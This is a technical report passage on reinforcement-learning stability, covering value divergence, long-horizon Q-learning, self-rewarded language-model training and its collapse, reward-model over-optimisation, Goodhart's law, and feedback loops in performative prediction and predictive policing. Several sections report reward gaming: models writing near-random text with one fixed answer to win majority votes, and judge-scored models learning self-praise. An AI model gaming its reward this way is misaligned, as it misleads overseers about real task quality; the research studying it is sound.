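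Layer normalisation prevented divergence on Walker2d, but stable estimates didn't guarantee good performance. Bu and colleagues trained 32 pairs of agents, one in each pair with layer normalisation and one without. The rule stopped 17 of the plain agents and none of the normalised ones. In the 15 pairs where both agents finished, the normalised agents had a median return of about 85, compared with 252 for the plain ones. This doesn't show that layer normalisation lowers returns in general, because the comparison leaves out every plain agent that failed and 80,000 steps is a short run.

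### Batch normalisation and training without a target network

Batch normalisation rescales each unit's signal using its mean and variance over a batch of examples. The estimated value of one state can then depend on which other states are in the batch. The network can avoid this by using stored averages, but these may not match the actions of the current policy.

Batch normalisation can use either the current batch's statistics or stored averages, and the choice can decide whether training works. *An Investigation of Batch Normalization in Off-Policy Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) found that using batch statistics in one step of the algorithm made the value estimates much less accurate and the policy much worse. Using stored averages in the same step gave stable learning and better results than no normalisation.

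For algorithms that choose among a few discrete actions, *On BatchNorm Forward Modes in Value-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports nearly the opposite. In C51, a relative of DQN, computing the targets with batch statistics instead of stored ones turned batch normalisation from harmful to helpful. Training then remained stable with up to 12 updates per action. Neither kind of statistic is therefore safe for every algorithm.

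The 2026 paper also tested PQN, a version of Q-learning with neither a replay buffer nor a separate target network. Over 400 million frames on 26 Atari games, PQN performed about as well with suitable batch normalisation as with layer normalisation, and finished with a higher overall score. This shows that deep Q-learning can be stable without a target network. But dropping the replay buffer also brings the data closer to the current policy, so normalisation may not be the only reason PQN was stable.

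### Does Q-learning scale to long tasks?

Even without diverging, a network can fail because small errors accumulate through its targets. *Q-learning is not yet scalable* notes that most real-world successes of reinforcement learning have come from on-policy algorithms, including those that train language models to reason. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence about why Q-learning lags behind.

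One study trained offline agents on four difficult simulated robot tasks with up to a billion transitions, about a thousand times the usual amount. It also removed other difficulties, such as learning from images and poor coverage of the task. None of the four standard methods tested solved all the tasks, and all four failed completely at the hardest, moving eight cubes. A network 35 times larger, with 591 million parameters, helped on some tasks but wasn't enough.

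A simpler experiment isolates the length of the task. A combination lock has *H* states in a row. In each state, one of two actions moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. Every step costs 1 until the agent reaches the end. If each bootstrapped target adds an error *e* in the same direction, the error *h* steps from the end is roughly

$$h\,e \;\text{ with one-step targets}, \qquad \frac{h}{n}\,e \;\text{ with } n\text{-step targets}$$

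For *e* = 0.01 and 4,096 steps, this is about 41 with one-step targets and 0.64 with 64-step targets. At the first state, the right action is worth 1 more than the wrong one, so the agent can choose wrongly if the errors in their estimated values differ by more than 1.

Park and colleagues found this pattern when they compared DQN with one-step and 64-step targets on locks of 256 to 4,096 states. The two versions had similar TD errors, but the one-step version's value estimates were much further from the true values, and the gap grew with distance from the end. Its TD error was small because each estimate was consistent with the next one, even though both were wrong. Its performance also fell faster as the lock got longer. Larger networks, lower learning rates and slower target networks helped little or not at all.

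Multi-step targets substantially improved results on the robot tasks, as did splitting the policy into a part that chooses subgoals and a part that reaches them. SHARSA, which combines both, was the only method to make real progress on all four tasks, but no method mastered all of them.

Multi-step targets include the rewards of whatever actions the data contain, so if those actions were poor, longer targets underestimate what a better policy could earn. *Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (2026) therefore uses recorded trajectories as constraints. On average, an optimal value can't be lower than the rewards from the next *n* recorded steps plus the optimal value of the state they lead to, so the method penalises estimates that violate inequalities of this kind. On the longest task in the OGBench benchmark, a giant maze for a simulated humanoid, it succeeded 75.7% of the time. One-step learning solved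 none of the maze's five tasks, and *n*-step learning got worse beyond *n* = 4. The penalties introduce some bias when outcomes are random, but the paper bounds it.

*Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (Xu, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) uses the critic's value estimates to determine how much of each recorded trajectory goes into the training target. The method samples several alternative actions from a policy that imitates the data. It extends the target through the recorded action only if the critic's estimate for that action is at least as high as its estimate for the best alternative. Otherwise, it uses a one-step target. The method outperformed earlier ones on long tasks, including the combination lock, even though the critic's estimates select part of its training signal. A wrong estimate can still make the method extend the target through a poor recorded action or stop short of a good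 one.

Another approach is to abandon TD learning. *RL without TD learning* (Park, 2025) proposes a divide-and-conquer algorithm for long tasks. An algorithm that could repeatedly combine the values of two halves of a trajectory would need only 12 levels of combination for a 4,096-step task, instead of a chain of 4,096 one-step updates.

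## What happens when language models score their own training data?

Reinforcement learning of language models mostly avoids the long chains of bootstrapped updates that hold Q-learning back on long tasks. The state is the question plus the text written so far, each action adds a token (a word or part of one), and the reward usually arrives once, when the answer is complete. It may come from a verifier, a program that checks the final answer or runs the code, or from a learned reward model that scores the text. Training then raises the probability of answers *y* to a question *x* that scored above some baseline *b*:

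$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[(R(y)-b)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

The derivation in *Off-Policy RL* (2025) includes a proof that a baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged, as long as it doesn't depend on the sampled answer. A good baseline only reduces noise. PPO, a standard algorithm, trains a value network to predict the reward. GRPO, a common alternative, samples a group of answers to the same question and compares each reward with the group average:

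$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \bar r}{s}$$

where *s* is either the standard deviation of the group's rewards or simply 1. If four answers out of ten are correct and a verifier gives each of those a reward of 1, then with *s* = 1 the correct answers get +0.6 and the others −0.4.

Training a language model this way uses function approximation, because one set of parameters serves every question, and it is partly off-policy. But it involves little bootstrapping, because a verifier's results and a group average both come from actual outcomes. PPO can reintroduce some by using the value network's predictions for unfinished text as targets. When the network serves only as a baseline, even a badly wrong prediction adds noise without biasing the average gradient. A 2025 value-based method that *Off-Policy RL* also covers replaces the unknown value of a question with the average reward, so it doesn't bootstrap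 either.

### Stale samples are a different problem

The samples rarely come from exactly the model that training updates. Separate software often generates the text, at lower numerical precision or with weights that are a few updates old, and trainers may take several gradient steps on each batch. Importance ratios can correct for the mismatch, but multiplying them over many tokens again produces extreme values. If the current model gives each token of a 1,000-token answer a probability 1% higher than the generating model did, the ratio for the whole answer is about 21,000.

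PPO therefore clips the ratios, usually to within 20% of 1. This reduces the variance but introduces a bias that more samples don't remove. With clipping, adding the same constant to every reward changes the average update, which doesn't happen on-policy.

Leaving out the ratios can also stop a model from learning to always give the better answer. Suppose a model that is never refreshed generates all the samples, and gives an answer worth 1 in 40% of cases and an answer worth 0.5 in the other 60%. Training on those samples weights each answer by its reward, so the trained model's probability of giving the better answer settles at 0.4/(0.4 + 0.3), or about 57%, and more training doesn't raise it.

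Exact importance ratios would make the average gradient correct here, so the problem is the error from estimating it with noisy or clipped samples. This differs from Baird's counterexample, where the average update diverges even with exact ratios. Fresher samples and better-matched sampling and training software reduce the estimation error. A target network would not help, because there is no bootstrapped target for it to delay.

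### One question, answered correctly 40% of the time

The loop is closer to the subject of this report when the model supplies its own reward. In majority-vote training, the model answers a question several times and earns a reward for each answer that agrees with the most common one. The most common answer serves as the label, so the training target comes from the model's own output, much like a bootstrapped value. Probabilities can't exceed 1, so they can't grow without bound as bootstrapped values can, but the model can become increasingly certain of a wrong answer.

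Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer the other 60%. In a typical group of ten, the wrong answer wins the majority vote, so the six wrong responses get +0.4 and the four correct ones get −0.6. The update then pushes the model in the opposite direction from an update based on a verifier's rewards.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, calculate where this leads when a penalty of strength β holds the model near its previous version. The penalty is on the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. If each round trains to its optimum, the majority answer's probability *p* changes to

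$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1-p)}$$

which multiplies its odds by $e^{1/\beta}$. With a factor of 2, and a vote that always goes to the more likely answer, the wrong answer's odds grow from 1.5 to 3, 6, 12 and so on. An outside check that rewards only the correct answer doubles the correct answer's odds instead:

| Probability of the correct answer | Start | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 5 rounds | 10 rounds |
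|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward from the majority vote | 40% | 25% | 14% | 7.7% | 2.0% | 0.07% |
| Reward from an outside check | 40% | 57% | 73% | 84% | 96% | 99.9% |

A single gradient step moves the model only part of the way in each round, but He and colleagues prove that the probability of the initial majority answer still converges to 1 if that answer stays the majority. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains a similar result.

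With small groups, the minority answer sometimes wins. In a vote among nine samples, the correct answer wins the first round 27% of the time, which raises its probability to 57% and makes it the more likely answer. Across all possible sequences of votes, about 20% of runs end with the model certain of the correct answer. Repeated voting therefore cuts the expected accuracy on this question from 40% to 20%. By symmetry, expected accuracy on a question that the model initially answers correctly 60% of the time rises to 80%. On a set with three such questions for every one like the first, average accuracy rises from 55% to 65%, although the votes add no outside information.

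The outside check helps most early. If it replaces the vote in the first round only, the correct answer reaches 57%, and later votes will usually favour it. After five rounds of voting, the odds against the correct answer are 48 to 1, and it would need six checked rounds to regain the lead. That estimate assumes the model still produces the correct answer, but the chance that at least one sample in a group of nine is correct is only 17%. If none is correct, all the rewards are zero and GRPO makes no update.

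Even if the check misjudges 30% of samples at random, the correct answer still earns 0.4 more reward on average than the wrong one, so its odds grow by a factor of 2^0.4, or about 1.3, per round. But a check that always accepts this particular wrong answer would be useless.

### The race between two answers

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, worked out the odds of such a race when training takes small steps. If two answers lead, each with its own adjustable score, the chance that the runner-up wins is approximately

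$$P(\text{runner-up wins}) \approx \Pr\!\left(Z > \frac{\zeta}{\bar\sigma\sqrt{\eta}}\right)$$

where *Z* is a standard normal variable, ζ is the initial gap between the two scores, η is the step size and σ̄ measures the noise in the votes. Smaller steps therefore favour whichever answer starts ahead, right or wrong. In a real network, the answers share parameters, so pushing down the less likely answers also moves the two leaders, and not always equally. Hwang and colleagues had to include this effect to predict the winners in language models accurately.

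A test of the theory used multiple-choice questions and three models from two families. A question counted as locked once one answer reached 95%. In the sets where training continued for 300 steps, 1,792 questions locked, and no other answer ever overtook the winning one.

Rewarding variety can prevent this, but its effect also depends on when it begins. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) reports experiments in which Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, answered 64 ten-option questions with single letters. The questions shared a small set of trainable parameters, and the model came to answer most of them with the same letter. With groups of 16 and 64 samples, an exploration bonus that kept a fresh model from collapsing could fail to reverse the collapse of another.

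### Majority voting on thousands of problems

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) describes training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the majority vote among its own answers in place of true labels. Each step used 16 problems, with 32 answers to each. When the model trained on DAPO, a set of about 17,400 competition problems, its accuracy on separate test problems at first rose as fast as with true labels. It peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps, at about twice the original model's accuracy and three quarters of the accuracy eventually reached with true labels.

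Test accuracy then collapsed as the self-assigned reward jumped, and the model began to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This policy is optimal for the reward because ten identical answers always agree. The 40% example can't produce this failure because it has only one question. A model that uses the same parameters for all questions can learn to give the same answer to each of them, so that its samples agree in every vote.

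Three changes helped. The first was stopping training early, and true labels for 1% of the problems were enough to find the peak. The second was training only on the one-third of problems with the strongest initial majorities, which delayed the collapse and allowed improvement over several passes through the data. The third was having the original model vote on the labels once and then keeping them fixed, which stabilised training at a similar level of performance. With fixed labels, the model can no longer earn full reward by giving the same answer to every problem.

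He et al. tested whether better settings could prevent the collapse. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the same kind of problems and tuned the temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of samples. The model eventually got worse under nearly every setting, and the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

Rewards based on the model's own confidence failed in stranger ways. One method rewards the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of its token probabilities. If each token has a probability of 90%, a ten-token answer has a probability of 35% and a hundred-token answer has a probability of about 0.003%, so the model learned to write very short answers. Methods that reward low average uncertainty per token led to repetition, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict. Majority voting and a measure called self-certainty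 degraded more slowly.

The damage can spread beyond mathematics. According to *Co-rewarding* (2025), models that collapsed under confidence-based rewards also scored worse on tests of code and general knowledge. Those scores hardly changed in models that collapsed under majority-vote rewards, possibly because these models had mainly learned to put a fixed answer in the box used for mathematical answers.

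In He and colleagues' experiments, training on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable for 600 steps, but with 512 or more, the self-assigned reward rose and accuracy fell. The results for 32 and 512 problems held across three random seeds. Shafayat and colleagues also found no collapse when they trained directly on 30 test problems. Their explanation is that the votes soon become unanimous, after which every answer earns the same reward and the gradient vanishes. A large set keeps supplying questions on which the model's answers still differ, so training keeps pushing the model towards consistency.

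### Why wrong votes can do little harm at first

It is still unclear why majority voting works so well early on, when many of its labels are wrong. In one test, He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems chosen because nearly all the initial majority answers were wrong, and the model still improved on other problems.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain this by looking at whole batches. In their measurements, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the answer to that question, because updates for all the other questions moved the same parameters. A wrong label therefore does lasting harm only if it pushes in the same direction as other wrong labels. For large batches, they show that the misdirected part of the update, relative to the correct update, approaches

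$$R_\perp \to \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e}{s_g}\sqrt{\frac{\rho_e}{\rho_g}}$$

ε is the share of questions with wrong labels, $s_e$ and $s_g$ are the typical sizes of the errors and the correct gradients, and $\rho_e$ and $\rho_g$ measure how well each aligns across questions. If the errors share no direction, $\rho_e$ is zero and the errors cancel, however many there are.

They tested this by corrupting true labels on the same set of answers. After correcting for sampling noise, a cosine of 1 means that the corrupted labels move the model in the right direction on average:

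| Labels used for training | Share wrong | Cosine with the correct update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| True labels, flipped at random | 20% | 1.01 |
| True labels, flipped by a rule based on answer length | 20% | 0.29 |
| True labels, flipped by the same rule | 31% | −0.13 |

(Sampling error can push the estimate slightly above 1.)

Wilson and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same problems, once with votes as labels and once with true labels. After 20 steps, both runs had raised single-answer accuracy on a standard set of 500 problems by about 25 points. But voting mainly taught the model to give the answer it already gave most often more reliably. The accuracy of the majority among 64 answers rose only from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes, compared with 84.5% with true labels.

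These runs are consistent with the later collapse. They covered about 5,000 problems, fewer than the 6,400 to 9,600 that Shafayat and colleagues' model had seen by its peak. The errors also shared a small component from one step to the next, so they added up slightly faster than random errors would. A template answer is an extreme case of a shared error, since it pushes the model in the same direction on every question.

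### When the model also chooses the problems

Some systems write their own problems and measure difficulty by how often the model disagrees with itself. In R-Zero, a 2025 method, one copy of the model writes questions and another copy, the solver, answers each one several times. The first copy earns the most reward when the solver gives its most common answer half the time. R-Zero keeps the questions with moderate agreement and trains the solver on its most common answers to them.

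In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran this loop for ten rounds on Qwen3-4B-Base, with 10,000 candidate questions per round. The average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 46.17 to 49.10 by the third round, then fell to 34.60 by the tenth.

The measure of difficulty caused part of the trouble because questions with missing conditions or contradictions split the solver's votes, as hard questions do. In samples that the researchers graded with GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger outside model, the share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. Only 27.6% of the questions that passed the filter were valid, so selecting by predicted difficulty made the training data worse.

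A matched comparison suggests that these flawed questions hurt training. Li and colleagues had the outside model repair the 507 invalid questions in a set of 1,273. Training on the repaired set gave a final score of 49.91, compared with 46.54 for the original set. The repairs may also have improved the questions in other ways, although the researchers asked the model to change their difficulty as little as possible.

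Their own version, R-Quest, first trains the solver to reject invalid questions. During the rounds, the questioner loses reward for questions that most of the solver's responses reject, and a frozen copy of the original model screens out repeated types of problem. The two loops ended very differently:

| Measure | R-Zero | R-Quest |
|---|---|---|
| Best mathematics score (start: 46.17) | 49.10, round 3 | 51.92, round 10 |
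| Mathematics score in round 10 | 34.60 | 51.92 |
| Five commonest problem types, share of round 5 training data | 69% | 24% |
| Valid questions in round 10, before filtering | 49% | at least 94.5% |
| Majority answer correct on valid questions in round 10 | 2% | 55% |

R-Quest shows the clearest lasting gain among these experiments, but its solver learned to judge questions with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, which labeled the examples for its initial training. Those examples also made up a tenth of the solver's training data in every later round. Performance collapsed late in training without the validity feedback, but it declined more gently and stayed above the starting score when only the check for repetition was removed. The ten-round comparison covers only one model.

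Other systems that write their own tasks have neither collapsed nor improved for long. *Dr. Zero* (2026) describes search agents that made most of their gains within about 50 steps and gained little or nothing from later iterations. The vision-language models in *MM-Zero* (2026) were still gaining accuracy after five iterations, but that is too few to rule out a later fall, since R-Zero had also shown no decline in its first three rounds. R-Few, the method in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), also selects problems of medium difficulty, but it draws them from both a human-written pool and its own, and shows the questioner a few human-written examples.

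### Judging open-ended answers

Voting works only when a program can compare the answers. For essays or advice, a model can instead write several replies, rank them, and train to prefer the ones it ranked highest. If its rankings favour long or flattering replies, the next model writes more of them and may rank them just as favourably. Voting has little further effect once the answers agree, but a model judging its own replies can always find one slightly better than another, so training can keep reinforcing the bias.

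*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a related failure in models that predict how a computer environment will respond to an agent. When a judge model scored the predictions, training encouraged text that praised itself. The developers based part of the reward on a rule-based check that the judge's biases couldn't affect, and gave no credit for self-praise in parts of the output that had a definite correct answer.

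A model can check its own work successfully when checking is much easier than solving. In experiments by He and colleagues, models trained on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver must write an arithmetic expression equal to a given number, and each model verified its own solutions. The accuracy of their verdicts dropped around step 200 but then recovered, and the share of correct solutions kept rising. A version of the model that was better at following instructions started above 60% and finished above 80%. Countdown suits self-checking unusually well because verifying a solution takes only a short calculation and doesn't depend on how the model found it.

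### Over-optimising a learned reward model

Most training on open-ended tasks uses a separate reward model, fitted to human preferences and often fixed while the language model trains. Its scores don't shift with the language model as a vote does, but the language model still determines which texts get scored. Training can therefore lead the language model to produce texts that the reward model overrates, and these errors go uncorrected unless people judge those texts too. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the language model gets better at earning a high score, but the score stops tracking what users want.

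Gao and colleagues measured this in 2022. They used one large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement (the "gold" score), trained smaller reward models on its preferences, and optimised language models against the smaller ones. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model, they fitted the gold score under reinforcement learning with

$$R_{\text{gold}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\ln d)$$

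where α and β are fitted constants. The curve rises, peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and falls back to its starting level at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$. On the fitted curve, the whole gain is therefore gone at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak, while the smaller reward model may still report progress.

Later work found the same pattern in other methods. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which quality rose and then fell even though the language model trained directly on preferences, without a reward model. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), also reports the pattern in methods that use the score only to select among finished answers, and notes that quality can begin to fall before the first pass through the training data ends. Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no clean law for how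 it affects the turning point, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* treats this as an open problem.

Wilson and colleagues' measurements suggest why a fairly accurate reward model can still cause a decline. On mathematics problems, the update from one such model pointed in nearly the same direction as the correct update (a cosine of 0.98). But unlike the majority vote's errors, the reward model's errors pointed the same way across questions, so a larger batch would not cancel them. The measurements cover one language model before training began, and don't show how quickly such errors build up.

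## Does a model that chooses its own training data optimise out of control?

A language model whose reward-model score keeps rising while its answers get worse is one picture of optimisation out of control. Baird's weights, which grow for ever while every reward stays at zero, are another. The word "runaway" covers at least five different claims, and value divergence supports only the first two:

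| Claim | Example | Does value divergence support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters grow without bound | Baird's counterexample | Yes, by definition |
| Estimates inflate | Atari agents with estimates above a million | Yes, although noisy maxima also inflate estimates that stay bounded |
| The agent pursues a proxy at the expense of the true goal | A language model that exploits its reward model | No, this can happen with perfectly accurate values |
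| Early habits become entrenched | The robot that settles for the stairwell | No, the cause is missing or neglected evidence |
| Capability compounds | An agent whose skill makes it ever faster at gaining skill | No, what grows is an error |

Even the first claim fails for linear Q-learning if the agent follows its own estimates closely enough, by Meyn's boundedness theorem.

### Do inflated values still rank actions?

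A greedy agent takes the action with the highest estimate, so only the order of its estimates affects what it does. If every estimate doubles, the agent acts exactly as before, so growth by itself doesn't make its behaviour more extreme. Growth does affect a softmax agent with a fixed temperature, because wider gaps between estimates make it explore less, but the effect ends once the agent always takes the action with the highest estimate.

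A stronger argument against runaway optimisation is that divergence usually makes an agent incompetent, because its inflated values no longer rank the actions well. For linear estimates of a fixed target policy, the algebra supports this. If the fastest-growing error lies along an eigenvector *v* of *A*, with eigenvalue −λ, then after many updates

$$\theta_t \approx c\,(1+\alpha\lambda)^t\,v$$

*A* doesn't depend on the rewards, so they affect only the number *c*. In the long run, they can change the ranking only by changing the sign of *c*.

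The problem with one state and two actions illustrates this if the approximator is given a second weight. The estimates are now *w* + *u*/2 for action *x* and 2*w* for action *y*, so the approximator can represent any pair of values. The agent acts at random, γ is 0.99, and both weights start at zero. If *x* earns 1 and *y* earns nothing, the optimal values are 100 and 99. Under Q-learning's average updates, both estimates instead grow without bound, and the estimate for *y* ends up about 58% higher than the one for *x*. The same happens if the rewards are swapped, so the agent ends up preferring *y* whether or not it is the better action.

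A neural network's features change during training, so this derivation doesn't carry over directly. But the robot controllers that Yue and colleagues studied behaved similarly, because their preferred actions also stopped changing late in training.

Moderate inflation of value estimates is less destructive. Some of van Hasselt and colleagues' Atari agents played reasonably well with estimates around 1,000, ten times the possible maximum. An inflated estimate is therefore weak evidence that an agent plays badly, but an estimate that keeps growing will probably stop reflecting the rewards.

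This also counts against the idea that divergence could make capability compound, which would require each gain in skill to make the next gain larger. Self-play is a better candidate for compounding, since a stronger player gives itself stronger opposition. But in self-play the rules of the game determine who won, and the value estimate doesn't need to diverge for the player to improve.

### When a prediction changes the outcome

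In Baird's problem, the estimates grow while the outcomes stay the same. Many predictions outside reinforcement learning change the outcomes they predict. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that expects a borrower to default, charges a high interest rate, and so makes default more likely.

They write 𝒟(θ) for the data that result from using a model with parameters θ. Retraining fits the next model to the data that the last one produced:

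$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

Whether this settles down depends on three numbers. The sensitivity *s* limits how far the data distribution moves when the parameters move by one unit. The loss must curve upwards in the parameters by at least *m* everywhere, and its gradient must change by at most *L* per unit of change in the parameters or the data. If *G*(θ) is the model that retraining produces from θ, then

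$$\|G(\theta)-G(\theta')\| \le \frac{sL}{m}\,\|\theta-\theta'\|$$

Retraining therefore converges to a single stable model if the data respond weakly enough, that is, if *s* < *m*/*L*. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the same condition.

Suppose that the outcome is always 1 + *s*θ when the model predicts θ, and that the loss is the squared error, for which *m* = *L*. The best fit is to predict the outcome just observed, so each round replaces θ with 1 + *s*θ. Starting from θ = 0:

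| Response *s* | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.875 | converges to 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | grows without bound |
| 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 4.75 | 8.125 | grows without bound |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | oscillates |

If the response is negative, outcomes move against the prediction, as when a forecast of heavy traffic leads drivers to take other roads. The condition then applies to the size of *s*, ignoring its sign.

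The third row looks like the two-state problem under exact fitting, where *w* grows by 18.8% per round. However, the outcomes in the third row actually rise with the predictions. A default rate can't exceed 100%, so in a case like the bank's, the growth would eventually stop.

Retraining can fail to converge if the data change abruptly in response to the model, even when everything is bounded. If the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least one half, and 1 otherwise, retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever, and no stable model exists. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that such jumps are common in practice, because people often act on a prediction only when it crosses a threshold. An ε-greedy agent's behaviour also jumps when one of two estimates overtakes the other, which is why the agent in Gordon's example chatters. Perdomo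 and colleagues simulated loan applicants who adjust their records to suit the bank's model. Retraining settled near the best model when the applicants responded weakly and oscillated when they responded strongly.

Convergence doesn't guarantee a good result. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a problem in which retraining converges to the worst possible model, when each model is judged on the data it produces, if *s* is between half the threshold and the threshold. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) proves convergence under other conditions, which allow some losses that don't curve upwards everywhere but make different assumptions about how the data respond.

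### Patrols that follow their own records

The performative model assumes that each round's data accurately represent the world at that time. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) study a predictor that receives data only from the places it selects.

Their model has one police officer and two areas, A and B. An urn holds one ball for each recorded crime, coloured by area. Every morning a ball is drawn at random, and the officer visits the area matching its colour. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. The share of balls of each colour is the system's estimate of where crime happens.

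If both areas have the same crime rate, the shares settle at a random split that depends on the starting balls. With one ball of each colour at the start, every split is equally likely, so there is a 20% chance that one area ends up with more than 90% of the patrols. If the rates differ at all, even 10% versus 11%, the area with more crime eventually gets every patrol.

Convergence to the limit in that theorem can be extremely slow. On average, B's records grow as A's records raised to the power 1.1. If A and B started with equal numbers of records, the patrols would reach a 90–10 split only after A's records had grown by a factor of about 3.5 billion. Larger differences in crime speed this up, and so does forgetting old records, because new ones then count for more.

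Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn model with drug-crime data from Oakland, giving each record a 1% chance of disappearing each day. The two areas with the most past incidents had estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 incidents per day, so patrols allocated in proportion to crime would spend 56.7% of their time in the first area. In the simulation, patrols eventually went only to that area.

Crimes that residents report don't depend on where the officer goes, so adding them weakens the effect. When reported and discovered crimes have equal weight, the urn's formula gives the first Oakland area about 60% instead of 56.7%. This assumes that residents report crime at its true rate.

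The proposed correction discards some discovered crimes. If the officer goes to A 90% of the time, the system drops 90% of the crimes discovered in A and 10% of those discovered in B. The expected number of new records per day is then

$$0.9 \times \lambda_A \times 0.1 = 0.09\,\lambda_A \quad\text{for A}, \qquad 0.1 \times \lambda_B \times 0.9 = 0.09\,\lambda_B \quad\text{for B}$$

where λ is the crime rate. The two areas now gain records in proportion to crime, however the patrols are divided. In simulations, this also brought PredPol, a commercial system, close to the right allocation on average, although its predictions remained noisy. The correction needs some patrols in both areas, and Ensign and colleagues warn that it may fail if officers discover crime at different rates in different places.

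The urn has no bootstrapping and no shared parameters. It runs away because it counts crimes without dividing by the number of visits. A bandit learner averages the reward per visit, so it would learn rates of about 10% and 11% as long as it kept visiting both areas. A learner that chooses its own data therefore runs away in this way only if its estimate does not correct for that choice, and the allocation then becomes extreme, not unbounded.

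### Pursuing a proxy too far

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what someone wants. According to Goodhart's law, a proxy tends to stop tracking the goal once someone optimises it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains geometrically why this happens even when the agent computes all its values exactly.

Every policy has an occupancy measure η, which lists how often, with discounting, it takes each action in each state. The possible occupancy measures form a many-dimensional shape with flat faces, and a policy's expected return is η · *R*, where *R* lists the rewards. Training on a proxy reward moves η through this shape in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest. In the interior, the true return also rises if the angle between the proxy and true rewards is less than 90°. When the path reaches a face, it has to turn and follow that face, and the true return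 may then fall.

A simplified, two-dimensional example is a delivery robot with a two-hour shift. Scanning a parcel takes one minute and delivering one takes two. The true return is the number of deliveries, but the proxy counts scans and deliveries equally. At first, training increases both at the same rate, until the robot makes 40 scans and 40 deliveries and has no time left. After that, it can raise the proxy only by giving up one delivery for every two extra scans. By the time it makes 120 scans and no deliveries, the proxy has risen from 80 to 120 and the true return has fallen from 40 to 0.

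*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* derives a stopping rule from this picture. If the designers know the largest possible angle between the proxy and the true reward, they can stop optimising as soon as the path turns so far that the return under some reward within that angle would fall. The robot would stop at 40 deliveries, avoiding the decline but falling short of the 60 it could make. In the paper's experiments, the true return often rose and then fell, across a wide range of environments and rewards.

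The alignment researcher John Wentworth, replying to a blog post about *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, objected that the main problem is generalisation, not approximation. If a proxy is never wrong by more than *e*, he argued, the outcome that maximises it is at most 2*e* worse than the best. In his view, real failures happen because optimisation reaches situations where the proxy is completely wrong, as when a bounty on dead snakes led people to farm snakes. One of the paper's researchers answered that the angle they use to measure the distance between proxy and goal gives every state and action the same weight, so a proxy that agrees with the goal only on familiar behaviour can still be far from it. Another reader doubted that training a language model resembles steepest ascent through the space of occupancy measures.

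*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a numerical example in which the proxy fails on something rare. A model can give three answers, with these properties:

| Answer | Initial probability | True acceptability | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy gives the better of the two common answers a higher reward. If training multiplies each answer's probability by exp(*r*/τ), where *r* is the proxy reward, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, average acceptability rises from 0.74 to about 0.86 as τ falls to 0.035. As τ falls further, the third answer takes up most of the probability and average acceptability drops towards 0.4.

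Whether further optimisation does harm depends partly on how often the proxy makes very large errors. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews a result in which further optimisation is useless if extreme errors are somewhat more common than extreme true values, and harmful if they are more common still. In the model in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a sufficiently capable agent that maximises the proxy does worse than one that ignores it, unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. A sufficiently limited agent can still benefit from a proxy with less information.

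These arguments concern the choice of objective, so they apply to any strong optimiser. A value learner with the wrong reward can pursue it too far without its estimates diverging. Baird's learner diverges even though its reward is correct.

### Treating learned value as reward

Values and rewards can also get mixed up when people teach an agent what they want. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may like vegetables, or may only expect better health later. An assistant that learns rewards from such choices may reward the means as well as the end. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study what happens when the learned reward contains a share *c* of the true value:

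$$\hat r = (1-c)\,r + c\,V_*$$

Here *V*\* counts future rewards relative to the long-run average.

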